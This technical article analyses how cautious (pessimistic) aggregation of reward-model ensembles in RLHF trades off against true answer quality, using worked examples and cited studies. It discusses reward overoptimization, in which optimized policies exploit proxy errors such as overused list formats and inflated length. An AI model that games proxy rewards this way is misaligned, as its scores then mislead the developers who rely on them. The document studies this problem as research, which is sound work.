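# What pessimistic aggregation of proxy rewards costs in true performance

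## Proxy scores, cautious ways to combine them, and what counts as a loss

Pessimistic aggregation combines several imperfect estimates of an answer's quality and gives the answer less than its average score when its quality is uncertain. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use it when they train or steer a model by automatic scores and want to avoid answers that score well without being good. But some answers with uncertain scores are better than the alternatives, and a cautious rule rejects them. The measured loss depends on what the cautious system is compared with, so the comparisons need to be defined before any figures can be interpreted.

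### Reward models and their errors

The scores usually come from a reward model, a component of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic pipeline Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers, fit a reward model to those preferences, and adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

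A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). In most implementations it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. The training data are pairs: an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, which is far easier than writing a good answer. To turn these choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

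P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs, where y⁺ is the answer the annotator preferred and y⁻ is the other one.

Developers care about the true reward r*(x, y), the actual quality of the answer, but nobody observes it during optimization. The reward model is a proxy for it. The proxy's errors do more damage under optimization than its accuracy on ordinary answers would suggest, because optimization favors answers with high scores, including those the reward model overrates.

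Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest case, where the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both the reward and the noise are normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, only Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)) points of true reward. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is noise. Under these assumptions the true reward still rises whenever the proxy score does, but in their experiments it eventually fell, so independent noise cannot fully explain the results. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, point to answers outside the reward model's training data. The model is roughly right about typical answers, but a wider search finds atypical ones that score well because of spurious correlations. Lambert's examples include verbose,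 confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful.

Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy so far that the true reward falls while the proxy score rises. Lambert explains that it differs from overfitting because the model does improve at the proxy objective, even on new examples. The problem is that the proxy objective doesn't fully match the true reward.

### Best-of-N and the KL penalty

Best-of-N sampling optimizes against a proxy without changing the language model. It draws N answers y₁, …, y_N to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score r̂:

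ŷ = the yᵢ with the largest r̂(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

In best-of-N sampling, a larger N means stronger optimization. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that with an imperfect reward model, true reward can start to fall once N passes a critical threshold.

Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's parameters, step by step, toward answers with higher scores. Unchecked, it can end in nonsensical text, so developers add a KL penalty. The penalty is a cost for moving the policy π (the model's distribution over answers) away from the reference policy π_ref, which is the model before optimization:

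maximize E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Both averages run over answers from π. According to Lambert this is the most popular form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026. The ideal solution has a closed form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y) / β)

When one answer scores β points higher than another, the formula multiplies its relative probability by about 2.7. A small β therefore means strong optimization, and a large β keeps the policy near the reference. An answer that the reference policy almost never produces stays rare unless its score is very high. This makes the formula somewhat cautious, but it ignores how reliable the score is. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also argues that the penalty limits the damage without directly addressing the reward model's errors, and that it restrains the policy even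 where the score is reliable.

Best-of-N has no explicit penalty, but we can still measure its strength by its KL divergence from the reference policy. This is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.2 nats (natural-logarithm units) for N = 512. Gao and colleagues treated this formula as exact, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that it is an upper bound. Equal KL does not mean equal optimization across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N, and they advise against using KL to compare the two. A fair comparison between degrees of pessimism should therefore hold the method fixed.

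### Gold reward models

Human labels are expensive, so researchers use a stand-in for the true reward when they study what optimization does to it. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They labeled pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell. Their fitted curve for best-of-N has the form d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. It peaks at d = a/(2b).

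Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and N up to 8,192. They varied the number M of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the highest gold reward across values of N grew roughly as √(log M). In their theoretical model, the achievable gain is of order √min(log M, K), where K is the KL budget, so raising K much beyond log M adds nothing more. The 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. They picked the best N by looking at the gold score, which a developer without a gold model cannot do.

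A gold reward model also makes errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that independent noise in the gold model looks exactly like an error that all the proxies share. A single stronger judge can therefore support conclusions about quality as that judge scores it, but conclusions about r* require further assumptions.

### Cautious scores

An ensemble is a set of k proxies r₁, …, r_k that score the same answer. Often they differ only in the random seed used in training. Where they disagree, the score depends more on chance in training than on the data, so it is less trustworthy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the mean, the minimum rule (which the paper calls worst-case optimization, or WCO) and the variance penalty (uncertainty-weighted optimization, or UWO). Eisenstein and colleagues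 also tried the mean minus the standard deviation.

Suppose five proxies give a familiar answer A the scores 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an unfamiliar answer B the scores 0.3, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4. Below, m is the mean of an answer's five scores and s² is their variance (dividing by 5).

| Rule | Formula | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | m | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | m − λs² | 1.00 | 1.24 |
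| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | m − λs² | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Mean minus standard deviation, λ = 1 | m − λs | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Minimum rule | lowest rᵢ | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The mean and the milder variance penalty select B, and the other rules select A. We can't tell from the scores which choice is right. If A's true reward is 1.0 and B's is 1.5, the stricter rules lose 0.5 by choosing A. If B's is 0.2, they gain 0.8.

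Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one expression. They imagine an adversary who may shift weight toward the lower scores but pays for doing so, at a price τ:

r_τ(x, y) = −τ · log[(1/k) · Σᵢ exp(−rᵢ(x, y)/τ)]

The adversary's result approaches the mean as τ goes to infinity and the minimum as τ goes to zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it is exactly the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to the KL weight β for simplicity, but note that the two have different roles and need not be equal.

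For answer B and τ = 1, the expression gives 1.22, close to the 1.24 in the table. The two values differ more under stronger pessimism. At λ = 3, the variance penalty gives B a score of −0.06, below the lowest of the five proxy scores. No reweighting of the proxies could produce that value, so a large λ can give a lower score than the minimum rule. The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a λ from one paper may not suit an ensemble with a different scale.

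Training also makes the proxies' scores hard to compare, because the Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores. Each proxy may therefore add its own constant to the scores of all answers to a given prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes a minimum across proxies meaningless, and they add a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. Afrin and Shihab show that these constants also inflate the measured disagreement between proxies, which affects the variance penalty.

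An uncertainty estimate need not come from an ensemble. The general form is a lower confidence bound:

r̂(x, y) − λ · u(x, y)

Here u is any non-negative measure of uncertainty, and λ = 0 gives the plain estimate. Yu and colleagues use a single reward model, train a second network to predict its internal features on typical answers, and take the prediction error as u. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead derives the lower bound from the statistical error in the fitted reward parameters, and applies it to best-of-N by choosing the answer with the highest bound.

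The bound holds only if u is large wherever the estimate is too high. Disagreement within an ensemble does not guarantee this. Afrin and Shihab prove that the proxies' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all proxies share. Eisenstein and colleagues observed such errors in practice, when assistants trained against an ensemble for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats. Pessimism based on disagreement can therefore penalize harmless disagreement and miss the errors that most need a penalty.

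### The value of a degree of pessimism

Fix the prompts, the reference policy, the proxies and the uncertainty measure. Let V(λ, N) be the expected true reward of the policy that results from optimizing the cautious score with degree λ at strength N:

V(λ, N) = E[r*(x, y)], with x from the prompts and y from the resulting policy

For reinforcement learning, β takes the place of N. V averages true rewards, so a lower cautious score is not in itself a loss. For example, subtracting the same penalty from the score of every answer to a prompt would not change which answers are chosen, so V would stay the same.

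The net effect compares a degree λ with the plain mean:

Net effect = V(λ, N) − V(0, N)

It can be positive or negative. Regret compares λ with the best degree in hindsight, and is zero only if nobody could have set λ better:

Regret = max over λ′ of V(λ′, N) − V(λ, N)

The total shortfall compares λ with an optimizer that has access to the true reward. Write V*(N) for the expected true reward when that optimizer picks the truly best of the same N candidates:

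Total shortfall = V*(N) − V(λ, N)

The terms used here are not standard. Afrin and Shihab use "regret" for the total shortfall. So do Huang and colleagues, who measure it against a good comparison policy rather than the best of N samples.

The total shortfall is the sum of the regret and a remainder, V*(N) − max over λ′ of V(λ′, N). Tuning λ removes only the regret. Reducing the remainder takes better proxies, a better uncertainty measure or a different method. Even a different method has limits. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method that works from an imperfect reward model has some shortfall against their comparison policy.

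Yu and colleagues sampled 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so V is accuracy. In this experiment, λ is a mixing weight that runs from 0, where only the reward model counts, to 1, where only the uncertainty penalty counts. The net effects and regrets below are calculated from their accuracies, with regret measured against the best of the six λ values they tried.

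| λ | V(λ, 512), % correct | Net effect, points | Regret, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | 72.5 | +1.3 | 8.5 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | +4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | +9.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | +9.8 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 79.8 | +8.6 | 1.2 |

An optimizer with access to the true reward would solve every problem where at least one of the 512 answers is correct. The accuracies do not show how many problems that is, but at λ = 0.8 the total shortfall cannot exceed 19 points.

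The measured advantage of pessimism also depends on the N used for the baseline. Plain best-of-N reached 78.9% at a smaller N, before its decline. The best cautious result at any N was 82.1%, so the advantage is 3.2 points, not 9.8, when each method uses its best N. The 3.2-point figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to adopt pessimism or simply sample fewer answers.

The net effect is itself a balance of gains and losses. Let y₀ be the answer that the plain mean selects from the N candidates, and y_λ the answer that the cautious rule selects from the same candidates. The gross loss counts only the cases in which caution rejected the better answer:

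Gross loss = E[max(0, r*(x, y₀) − r*(x, y_λ))]

The net effect equals the true reward gained by rejecting overrated answers, minus this gross loss. On 1,000 math problems, a net effect of +9.8 points could mean that 98 answers changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, or that 150 changed from wrong to right and 52 from right to wrong. Average accuracy is the same either way, but in the second case a better uncertainty measure could recover up to 52 answers. With reinforcement learning, the two policies generate their answers separately, so the answers have no natural pairing. One can compare average true reward prompt by prompt, but gains and losses on the same prompt then cancel, which tends to understate the gross loss.

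Coste and colleagues claim that pessimism with a small KL penalty prevents overoptimization "at no performance cost". They compared it with other training runs, including some that relied on a KL penalty alone and needed a much larger one. The claim can be entirely correct against those runs without ruling out regret, a total shortfall or a gross loss inside the average. They also warn that the minimum rule can reduce performance because it is so conservative. In the GSM8K results, λ = 0.4 scores no lower than the plain reward model but five points lower than λ = 0.8.

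## How cautious scoring rejects a good but unfamiliar answer

To see how cautious scoring loses true reward, suppose a model samples three answers to a single prompt and five proxies score each one. Answer A is the familiar, decent answer from the earlier example. Answer B, which has new scores here, is unfamiliar and better than A. Answer C is also unfamiliar, but three of the five proxies badly overrate it. The variances again use a divisor of 5.

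| Answer | Proxy scores | True reward | Mean | Variance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 0.9 |
| B, unfamiliar and good | 2.4, 1.6, 0.8, 2.0, 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.70 | 0.280 | 0.8 |
| C, unfamiliar and overrated | 3.0, 2.8, 0.2, 2.7, 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.76 | 1.738 | 0.1 |

The mean selects C, the worst of the three, by a margin of 0.06. The minimum rule selects A because A's lowest score is 0.9 and B's is 0.8. The variance penalty selects C when λ is below about 0.04, B when λ is between about 0.04 and 2.5, and A when λ is higher.

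| Rule | Selects | True reward | Net effect | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | C | 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Median | C | 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | B | 1.7 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation, λ = 1 | B | 1.7 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 3 | A | 1.0 | +0.8 | 0.7 |
| Minimum rule | A | 1.0 | +0.8 | 0.7 |

The minimum rule gains 0.8 over the mean but falls 0.7 short of choosing B. In a comparison with the mean alone, this prompt would count as a success. The gross loss is also zero, because it compares the cautious choice with C, the mean's choice. Only the total shortfall includes the loss from rejecting B.

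On a prompt where the model happens not to sample C, the mean selects B, the minimum rule still selects A, and the gross loss is 0.7. Let p be the share of prompts with C among the candidates, and assume that A and B are always there. The net effect of the minimum rule is then

0.8p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.7

This is positive only if C appears on more than 47% of prompts. A wider search finds more overrated answers, so p tends to rise with N, and the minimum rule looks better as optimization increases. The variance penalty with λ = 1 selects B either way, so its net effect is 1.5p, with no gross loss.

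### When a discount changes the ranking

For any rule of the form r̂ − λu, where r̂ is the estimated reward and u the uncertainty, A overtakes B exactly when

λ · (u_B − u_A) > r̂_B − r̂_A

Only the difference in uncertainty appears in this condition, so an equal discount on both answers never reverses the ranking. When B is the more uncertain answer, the reversal happens at a critical value:

critical λ = (r̂_B − r̂_A) / (u_B − u_A) = 0.70 / 0.276 ≈ 2.5

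The same calculation for C and B gives 0.06 / 1.458, or about 0.04. The wide range of λ that selects B therefore depends on C having six times B's variance. If the proxies disagreed about B as much as they do about C, and B's mean stayed at 1.70, C would outscore B at every λ, and A would outscore both once λ passed 0.44. No value of λ would then select B, and raising λ could only switch the choice from C, which is overrated, to A, which is mediocre.

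Proxies disagree about an answer mostly because the training comparisons provide little information about it, and this happens with good unfamiliar answers as well as bad ones. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) raise a related objection to methods that keep an agent close to its training data. Such methods block unfamiliar actions whether or not they are good, even where the value estimates are reliable. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that the method of Huang and colleagues, which limits how far the selected answers may drift from the model's usual ones, prevents the selection of "genuinely better responses" that are only slightly unusual.

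Yu and colleagues also ran a comparison that shows how much the choice of uncertainty measure matters. They had the second network behind their penalty predict the features of a randomly initialized network instead of those of the reward model. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school math problems, with λ again as a mixing weight between 0 and 1.

| λ | Reward-model features, best N | Random features, best N | Random features, N = 512 |
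|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 78.5% | 72.1% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 78.1% | 74.9% |
| 1.0 | 81.3% | 77.0% | 72.9% |

With random features, the caution penalty helps at N = 512, where plain best-of-N has already declined, but it lowers the best accuracy across all N. A developer who tested only at N = 512 would conclude that the penalty works.

Choosing the most familiar answer can also work better than following the reward model. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, plain best-of-N fell to 1.7% accuracy at N = 512, while Yu and colleagues reached 22.1% by ignoring the reward model and using familiarity alone. In one of their GSM8K cases, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000, which they attribute to the answer not following the required format. These tasks have a single correct result, so an unusual answer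 is probably more often a mistake than an improvement. I don't expect the same ratio in open-ended writing or research, where several answers can be good.

A reversal in best-of-N sampling affects only the answer the user receives, but in reinforcement learning it also changes what the model writes later. If the minimum score is the reward, answers like A get 0.9 and answers like B get 0.8, so each update slightly favors answers like A. Over many prompts, the policy moves toward behavior the preference data cover well. Average true reward may rise throughout, because the same updates remove answers like C.

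### The minimum rule gets harsher as the ensemble grows

The minimum rule has no λ, but the number of proxies k plays a similar role. If the k scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, their expected minimum lies c_k · σ below the mean. An and colleagues use the approximation

c_k ≈ Φ⁻¹((k − π/8) / (k − π/4 + 1))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and π is the number 3.14, not a policy. It slightly overstates the discount for small ensembles. The exact values are:

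| Proxies, k | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discount, in standard deviations | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.04 |

Adding proxies makes the mean more precise, but it also makes the minimum rule harsher. A developer who moves from five proxies to ten to get better estimates also makes that rule a third more pessimistic, perhaps without meaning to.

If the means and standard deviations of A and B in the example are the true ones, the expected minimum of five proxies is 0.93 for A and 1.08 for B. With ten proxies, it is 0.90 for A and 0.89 for B. B stays ahead with up to nine proxies and falls behind at ten, although neither answer has changed.

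The example's rejection of B with only five proxies was therefore bad luck, caused by the third proxy's score of 0.8. Without that proxy, B's lowest score would be 1.6 and the minimum rule would select it. Hahami and colleagues describe the general weakness that the rule discards everything from the ensemble except the lowest score.

The variance penalty uses all the scores and does not grow steadily harsher with k, but small ensembles estimate variance badly. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error at √(2/(k − 1)), or about 71% for five proxies. Overestimating B's variance by that much would lower the critical λ from 2.5 to about 1.5, and underestimating it would raise the critical λ to about 9. The boundary between accepting and rejecting a good answer is therefore much less precise than the configured value of λ.

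Even a very cautious minimum can work well. An and colleagues trained simulated robots on fixed datasets, scoring each action by the lowest of k networks' estimates of its long-run value. This penalized random actions more than actions like those in the data, and the difference grew with k. On the two tasks where they first varied k, using more networks produced policies that clearly beat the previous best method, though one task needed 500 networks.

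They attribute the need for so many networks to the networks' similarity. When the networks' estimates change in nearly the same way as the action changes, their estimates for unfamiliar actions also agree, so taking the minimum subtracts almost nothing. Training the networks to differ cut the required number to as little as a tenth. For normal scores whose errors have correlation ρ, the discount shrinks to c_k · σ · √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, ten proxies give a discount of 0.77σ, less than three independent proxies would give. Judging an ensemble's pessimism therefore requires knowing how correlated its members are as well as how many it has.

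### Arbitrary offsets between proxies

In the example so far, the five proxies score on a common scale. In practice, each proxy may add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt, and even one such constant can determine which answer wins.

Subtracting a constant from all of one proxy's scores doesn't change its preferences, but it can make the minimum rule select any of the three answers, depending on the proxy. For example, subtracting 5 from every score that the first proxy gives lowers each answer's mean by exactly 1, so the ranking by the mean stays the same. But the first proxy now gives every answer its lowest score, so the minimum rule depends on that proxy alone and selects C. Subtracting 5 from the fifth proxy's scores instead makes the rule select B, and subtracting it from the third's makes the rule select A.

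The variance penalty has the same problem in a less obvious form. If sᵢ is a proxy's score without its offset and cᵢ is the offset, then

Var(s + c) = Var(s) + Var(c) + 2 Cov(s, c)

Var(c) is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer is chosen. The covariance term can affect the choice because it differs between answers. With the offset on the first proxy, B's variance becomes 2.88 and A's becomes 4.00. B then has the higher mean and the lower variance, so no λ could make A score higher. Other offsets would make the penalty reject B at a smaller λ.

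To limit these offsets, Eisenstein and colleagues use the training term η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² for each pair, with η = 0.01. The offsets can also be removed after training by subtracting each proxy's average score over the candidates for the prompt. In the example, the lowest centered scores are −1.13 for A, −0.23 for B and −0.83 for C, so the minimum rule now selects B. Subtracting each proxy's score for A instead also removes every offset, but the lowest values are then 0 for A, −0.1 for B and −0.9 for C, so the rule selects A. A report that a system "uses the minimum" is therefore incomplete unless it also states how the scores were normalized.

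Constant offsets do not explain all the disagreement in real ensembles. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached ten scoring heads to one small language model and measured how much the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers varied across heads. A constant added to both of a head's scores cancels out of that gap, but the variation was still substantial.

### The 2023 comparison of aggregation rules

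Eisenstein and colleagues ran the main early test of the minimum rule on human preference data. They pretrained T5 models with five random seeds at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, giving 25 proxies per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with the source. Each ensemble had five members, which differed either in the pretraining seed or only in the fine-tuning seed.

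They compared the mean, the median, the mean minus one standard deviation, and the minimum, and judged the minimum "inferior to the alternatives" overall. The table shows average scores from a gold reward model for best-of-N selection using the ensembles with different pretraining seeds, with N = 64 for Reddit summaries and N = 32 for the assistant.

| Rule | Summaries, 220M proxies | Summaries, 3B proxies | Assistant, 220M proxies | Assistant, 3B proxies |
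|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.130 | 0.831 | 0.691 | 0.932 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.086 | 0.781 | 0.661 | 0.876 |
| Median | −0.155 | 0.757 | 0.683 | 0.892 |
| Minimum | −0.086 | 0.735 | 0.624 | 0.858 |
| Average single proxy | −0.244 | 0.585 | 0.600 | 0.811 |

Every aggregation rule beats a single proxy, but with 3-billion-parameter proxies, the minimum achieves only about 61% of the mean's improvement over a single proxy on summaries and about 39% on the assistant task. The differences look smaller in win rates against the unoptimized model, which are 90.0% for the mean and 88.3% for the minimum on summaries, and 81.6% and 79.2% on the assistant task. The minimum beat the mean with the smallest proxies on summaries, where individual proxies were least accurate and a cautious rule could catch more errors.

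Hahami and colleagues explain the weak result by saying that the minimum does badly when an ensemble is too small or its members are too correlated. Their results fit only part of that explanation. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds are less correlated than those that differ only in fine-tuning, yet the minimum trailed the mean by more in the less correlated ensembles in five of the six combinations of task and proxy size. In the sixth, the minimum beat the mean by almost the same amount in both kinds of ensemble. With 770-million-parameter proxies on the assistant task, for example, the deficit was 0.077 in the ensemble with different pretraining seeds and 0.040 in the other. I would expect this pattern if greater disagreement leads to larger discounts and more rejected good answers, but the differences are small and this explanation is mine.

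The milder cautious rule, the mean minus one standard deviation, gave mixed results in reinforcement learning. With the smallest assistant proxies and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.025), the diverse ensemble scored 0.64 under this rule and 1.22 under the plain mean. The fine-tuning ensemble scored higher under the cautious rule, with 0.24 compared to 0.04 under the mean.

A 2026 test by Afrin and Shihab found no clear difference between cautious scoring and averaging. It used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. Taking the minimum of the five scores and penalizing their variance each selected a correct answer on 10.8% of problems, and taking the mean did so on 10.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. Only 3% of the generator's answers were correct, and 59% of problems had no correct answer among the candidates, so the test could have missed a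 moderate effect in either direction.

### Errors that all the proxies share

Caution can justify some loss by protecting against overrated answers, but only when the proxies disagree about them. Suppose a fourth answer, D, has scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 and a true reward of 0.2. D has the highest mean, the highest minimum and as little variance as A, so the mean, the minimum rule and the variance penalty at any λ all select it. Pessimism therefore gains nothing on prompts where D is a candidate, while the minimum rule still loses 0.7 on prompts with only A and B. If D is the typical failure, caution lowers true reward without improving safety.

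Afrin and Shihab describe this with a simple model in which each proxy's error is a shared part plus an individual part. The average of J proxies then has error variance

Var(shared) + Var(individual) / J

while the expected disagreement is

((J − 1) / J) · Var(individual)

Averaging already reduces the individual part, and a penalty on disagreement acts on that same part again. Neither touches the shared part.

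Eisenstein and colleagues measured several changes that every member of the ensemble wrongly rewarded. The share of their assistant's answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers. As a likely reason for these shared errors, the researchers cite earlier work in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimated it far from the training data.

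Larger panels do not necessarily help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders, reports that the errors of nine leading language-model judges were so correlated that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. Afrin and Shihab give the effective size of an ensemble as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, ρ for the nine judges was about 0.44.

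### Evidence that proxies underrate unusual answers

Answer B's mean score was accurate, so only the penalty for disagreement counted against it. Real proxies may also score unusual answers too low on average. Most of the recent evidence on this concerns single reward models or judges, not pessimistic ensembles.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether human raters prefer typical text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which both answers had the same rating for correctness, and measured how probable each was under a language model without preference training. They then fitted

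r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + noise

where a positive α means that raters favor typical text. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models, both clearly above zero. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable, so α probably captures some real quality along with the bias.

A reward model that learns this preference passes it on to the policy. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy becomes proportional to

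π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so an answer that was originally ten times as likely as an equally good one becomes a hundred times as likely. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why trained models repeat a few stock jokes and story openings.

Proxies that learn from the same raters would share this bias, so it would lower B's mean score without raising their disagreement. The penalty for disagreement would then lower B's score a second time for being unusual. If every proxy scored B 0.3 too low, B's lead over A would shrink to 0.4 and the critical λ would fall from 2.5 to 1.4.

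A related problem arises with rare kinds of language. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) documents reward model bias against African American Language, which is rare in the public preference datasets used for training. In some cases, a model reversed its preference when the dialect of the text changed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines whether reward models favor the style of particular language models and implicates the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whose outputs are common in preference data.

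*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to 50 open-ended prompts. Six leading reward models agreed less with the average human rating when people considered the answers about equally good or when the raters disagreed. The first result is partly arithmetic, since correlations tend to fall when answers differ less in quality. But the study also reports that reward models give clearly different scores to answers that people like equally. Optimization then favors one of these answers without good reason, which reduces variety even if average quality holds up.

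*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) provides some counter-evidence. The study followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training and used the model from each stage to write and judge short stories. Training made the writing more predictable, but the models barely changed as judges. When they had to pick the better story, no judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as a percentage point, and the data rule out growth of more than about five points. The judges were general language models, though, and reward models may behave differently. In a follow-up, changes that made stories less predictable often broke them, which makes good novelty hard to isolate. Rewarding novelty alone is no remedy either. When asked which text was more creative, one judge preferred a story's words in scrambled order 87% of the time.

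Graders of math and computer tasks provide the most direct counts of rejected good answers. At one extreme, *Checking the Checkers* cites a math reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The review finds that model-based graders usually accept wrong solutions more often than they reject correct ones. On another math benchmark, a language-model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Specialized graders were more accurate than general models but missed valid variants of the expected answer, which is the same kind of error as rejecting B.

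*CUARewardBench* (2025) tested ensembles that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Majority voting made accepted runs more likely to be real successes, but it also increased the share of rejected runs that had succeeded. The paper argues that reliable rewards matter more than efficient use of samples, because developers can make up for lost runs by sampling more. That works if the rejected successes resemble the accepted ones. If the ensemble mostly rejects one unusual way of completing the task, sampling more will mainly add runs that complete it in the usual ways.

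## Why guarantees weaken for solutions the data barely cover

Lowering the penalty recovers some of the true performance that a cautious rule loses. The rest of the loss comes from good answers that no rule can identify because the data barely cover them.

The theory that separates these losses comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a system must learn a policy from a fixed dataset without trying out actions. Optimizing against a trained reward model is similar because the preference data are also fixed.

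### Competing with what the data cover

Let y* be the truly best answer to a prompt and ŷ the answer with the highest estimated reward r̂. The analysis by Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, splits the loss from choosing ŷ into two errors. For a single choice it reads:

r*(y*) − r*(ŷ) ≤ [r̂(ŷ) − r*(ŷ)] + [r*(y*) − r̂(y*)]

The bracket with ŷ is how much the estimate overrates the chosen answer. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation because the choice and the error depend on the same data, and an answer is often chosen because its error is large. The bracket with y* is how much the estimate underrates the best answer, which they call intrinsic uncertainty.

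Overrating can be large even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose 100 answers all have a true reward of 0, and each has one rating with a standard error of 1. The highest of the 100 ratings is then 2.51 on average, which is as far above the true reward as the minimum rule falls below it with 100 proxies.

Pessimism removes this part of the loss. Let Γ(y) be an error margin wide enough that, with high probability, |r̂(y) − r*(y)| ≤ Γ(y) for all answers at once. If the rule chooses the answer ŷ with the highest r̂ − Γ, then for every other answer y

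r*(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − Γ(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y) − Γ(y) ≥ r*(y) − 2Γ(y)

The chosen answer is therefore at most 2Γ(y) worse than y, however poorly the data cover the other answers. The guarantee weakens as the margin Γ(y) widens.

Take answers A and B from the earlier example, with true rewards of 1.0 and 1.7. Suppose the estimates are exactly right, but the margin is 0.05 for A and 0.8 for B. The lower bounds are then 0.95 and 0.90, so the rule chooses A, whose true reward is 0.7 lower than B's. The guarantee still holds, because comparison with A guarantees a true reward of at least 0.9 and comparison with B guarantees only 0.1.

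Jin and colleagues also prove that for any method, there is a problem and a dataset on which its expected loss is at least a constant fraction of the uncertainty about the best policy. Their own method matches this lower bound up to factors that depend on the size of the problem. With a finite set of actions, the uncertainty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the best action appears in the data. In tasks with several steps, the uncertainty from each step adds up. The best action need not be the most common one, so the learned policy can outperform the policy that produced the data.

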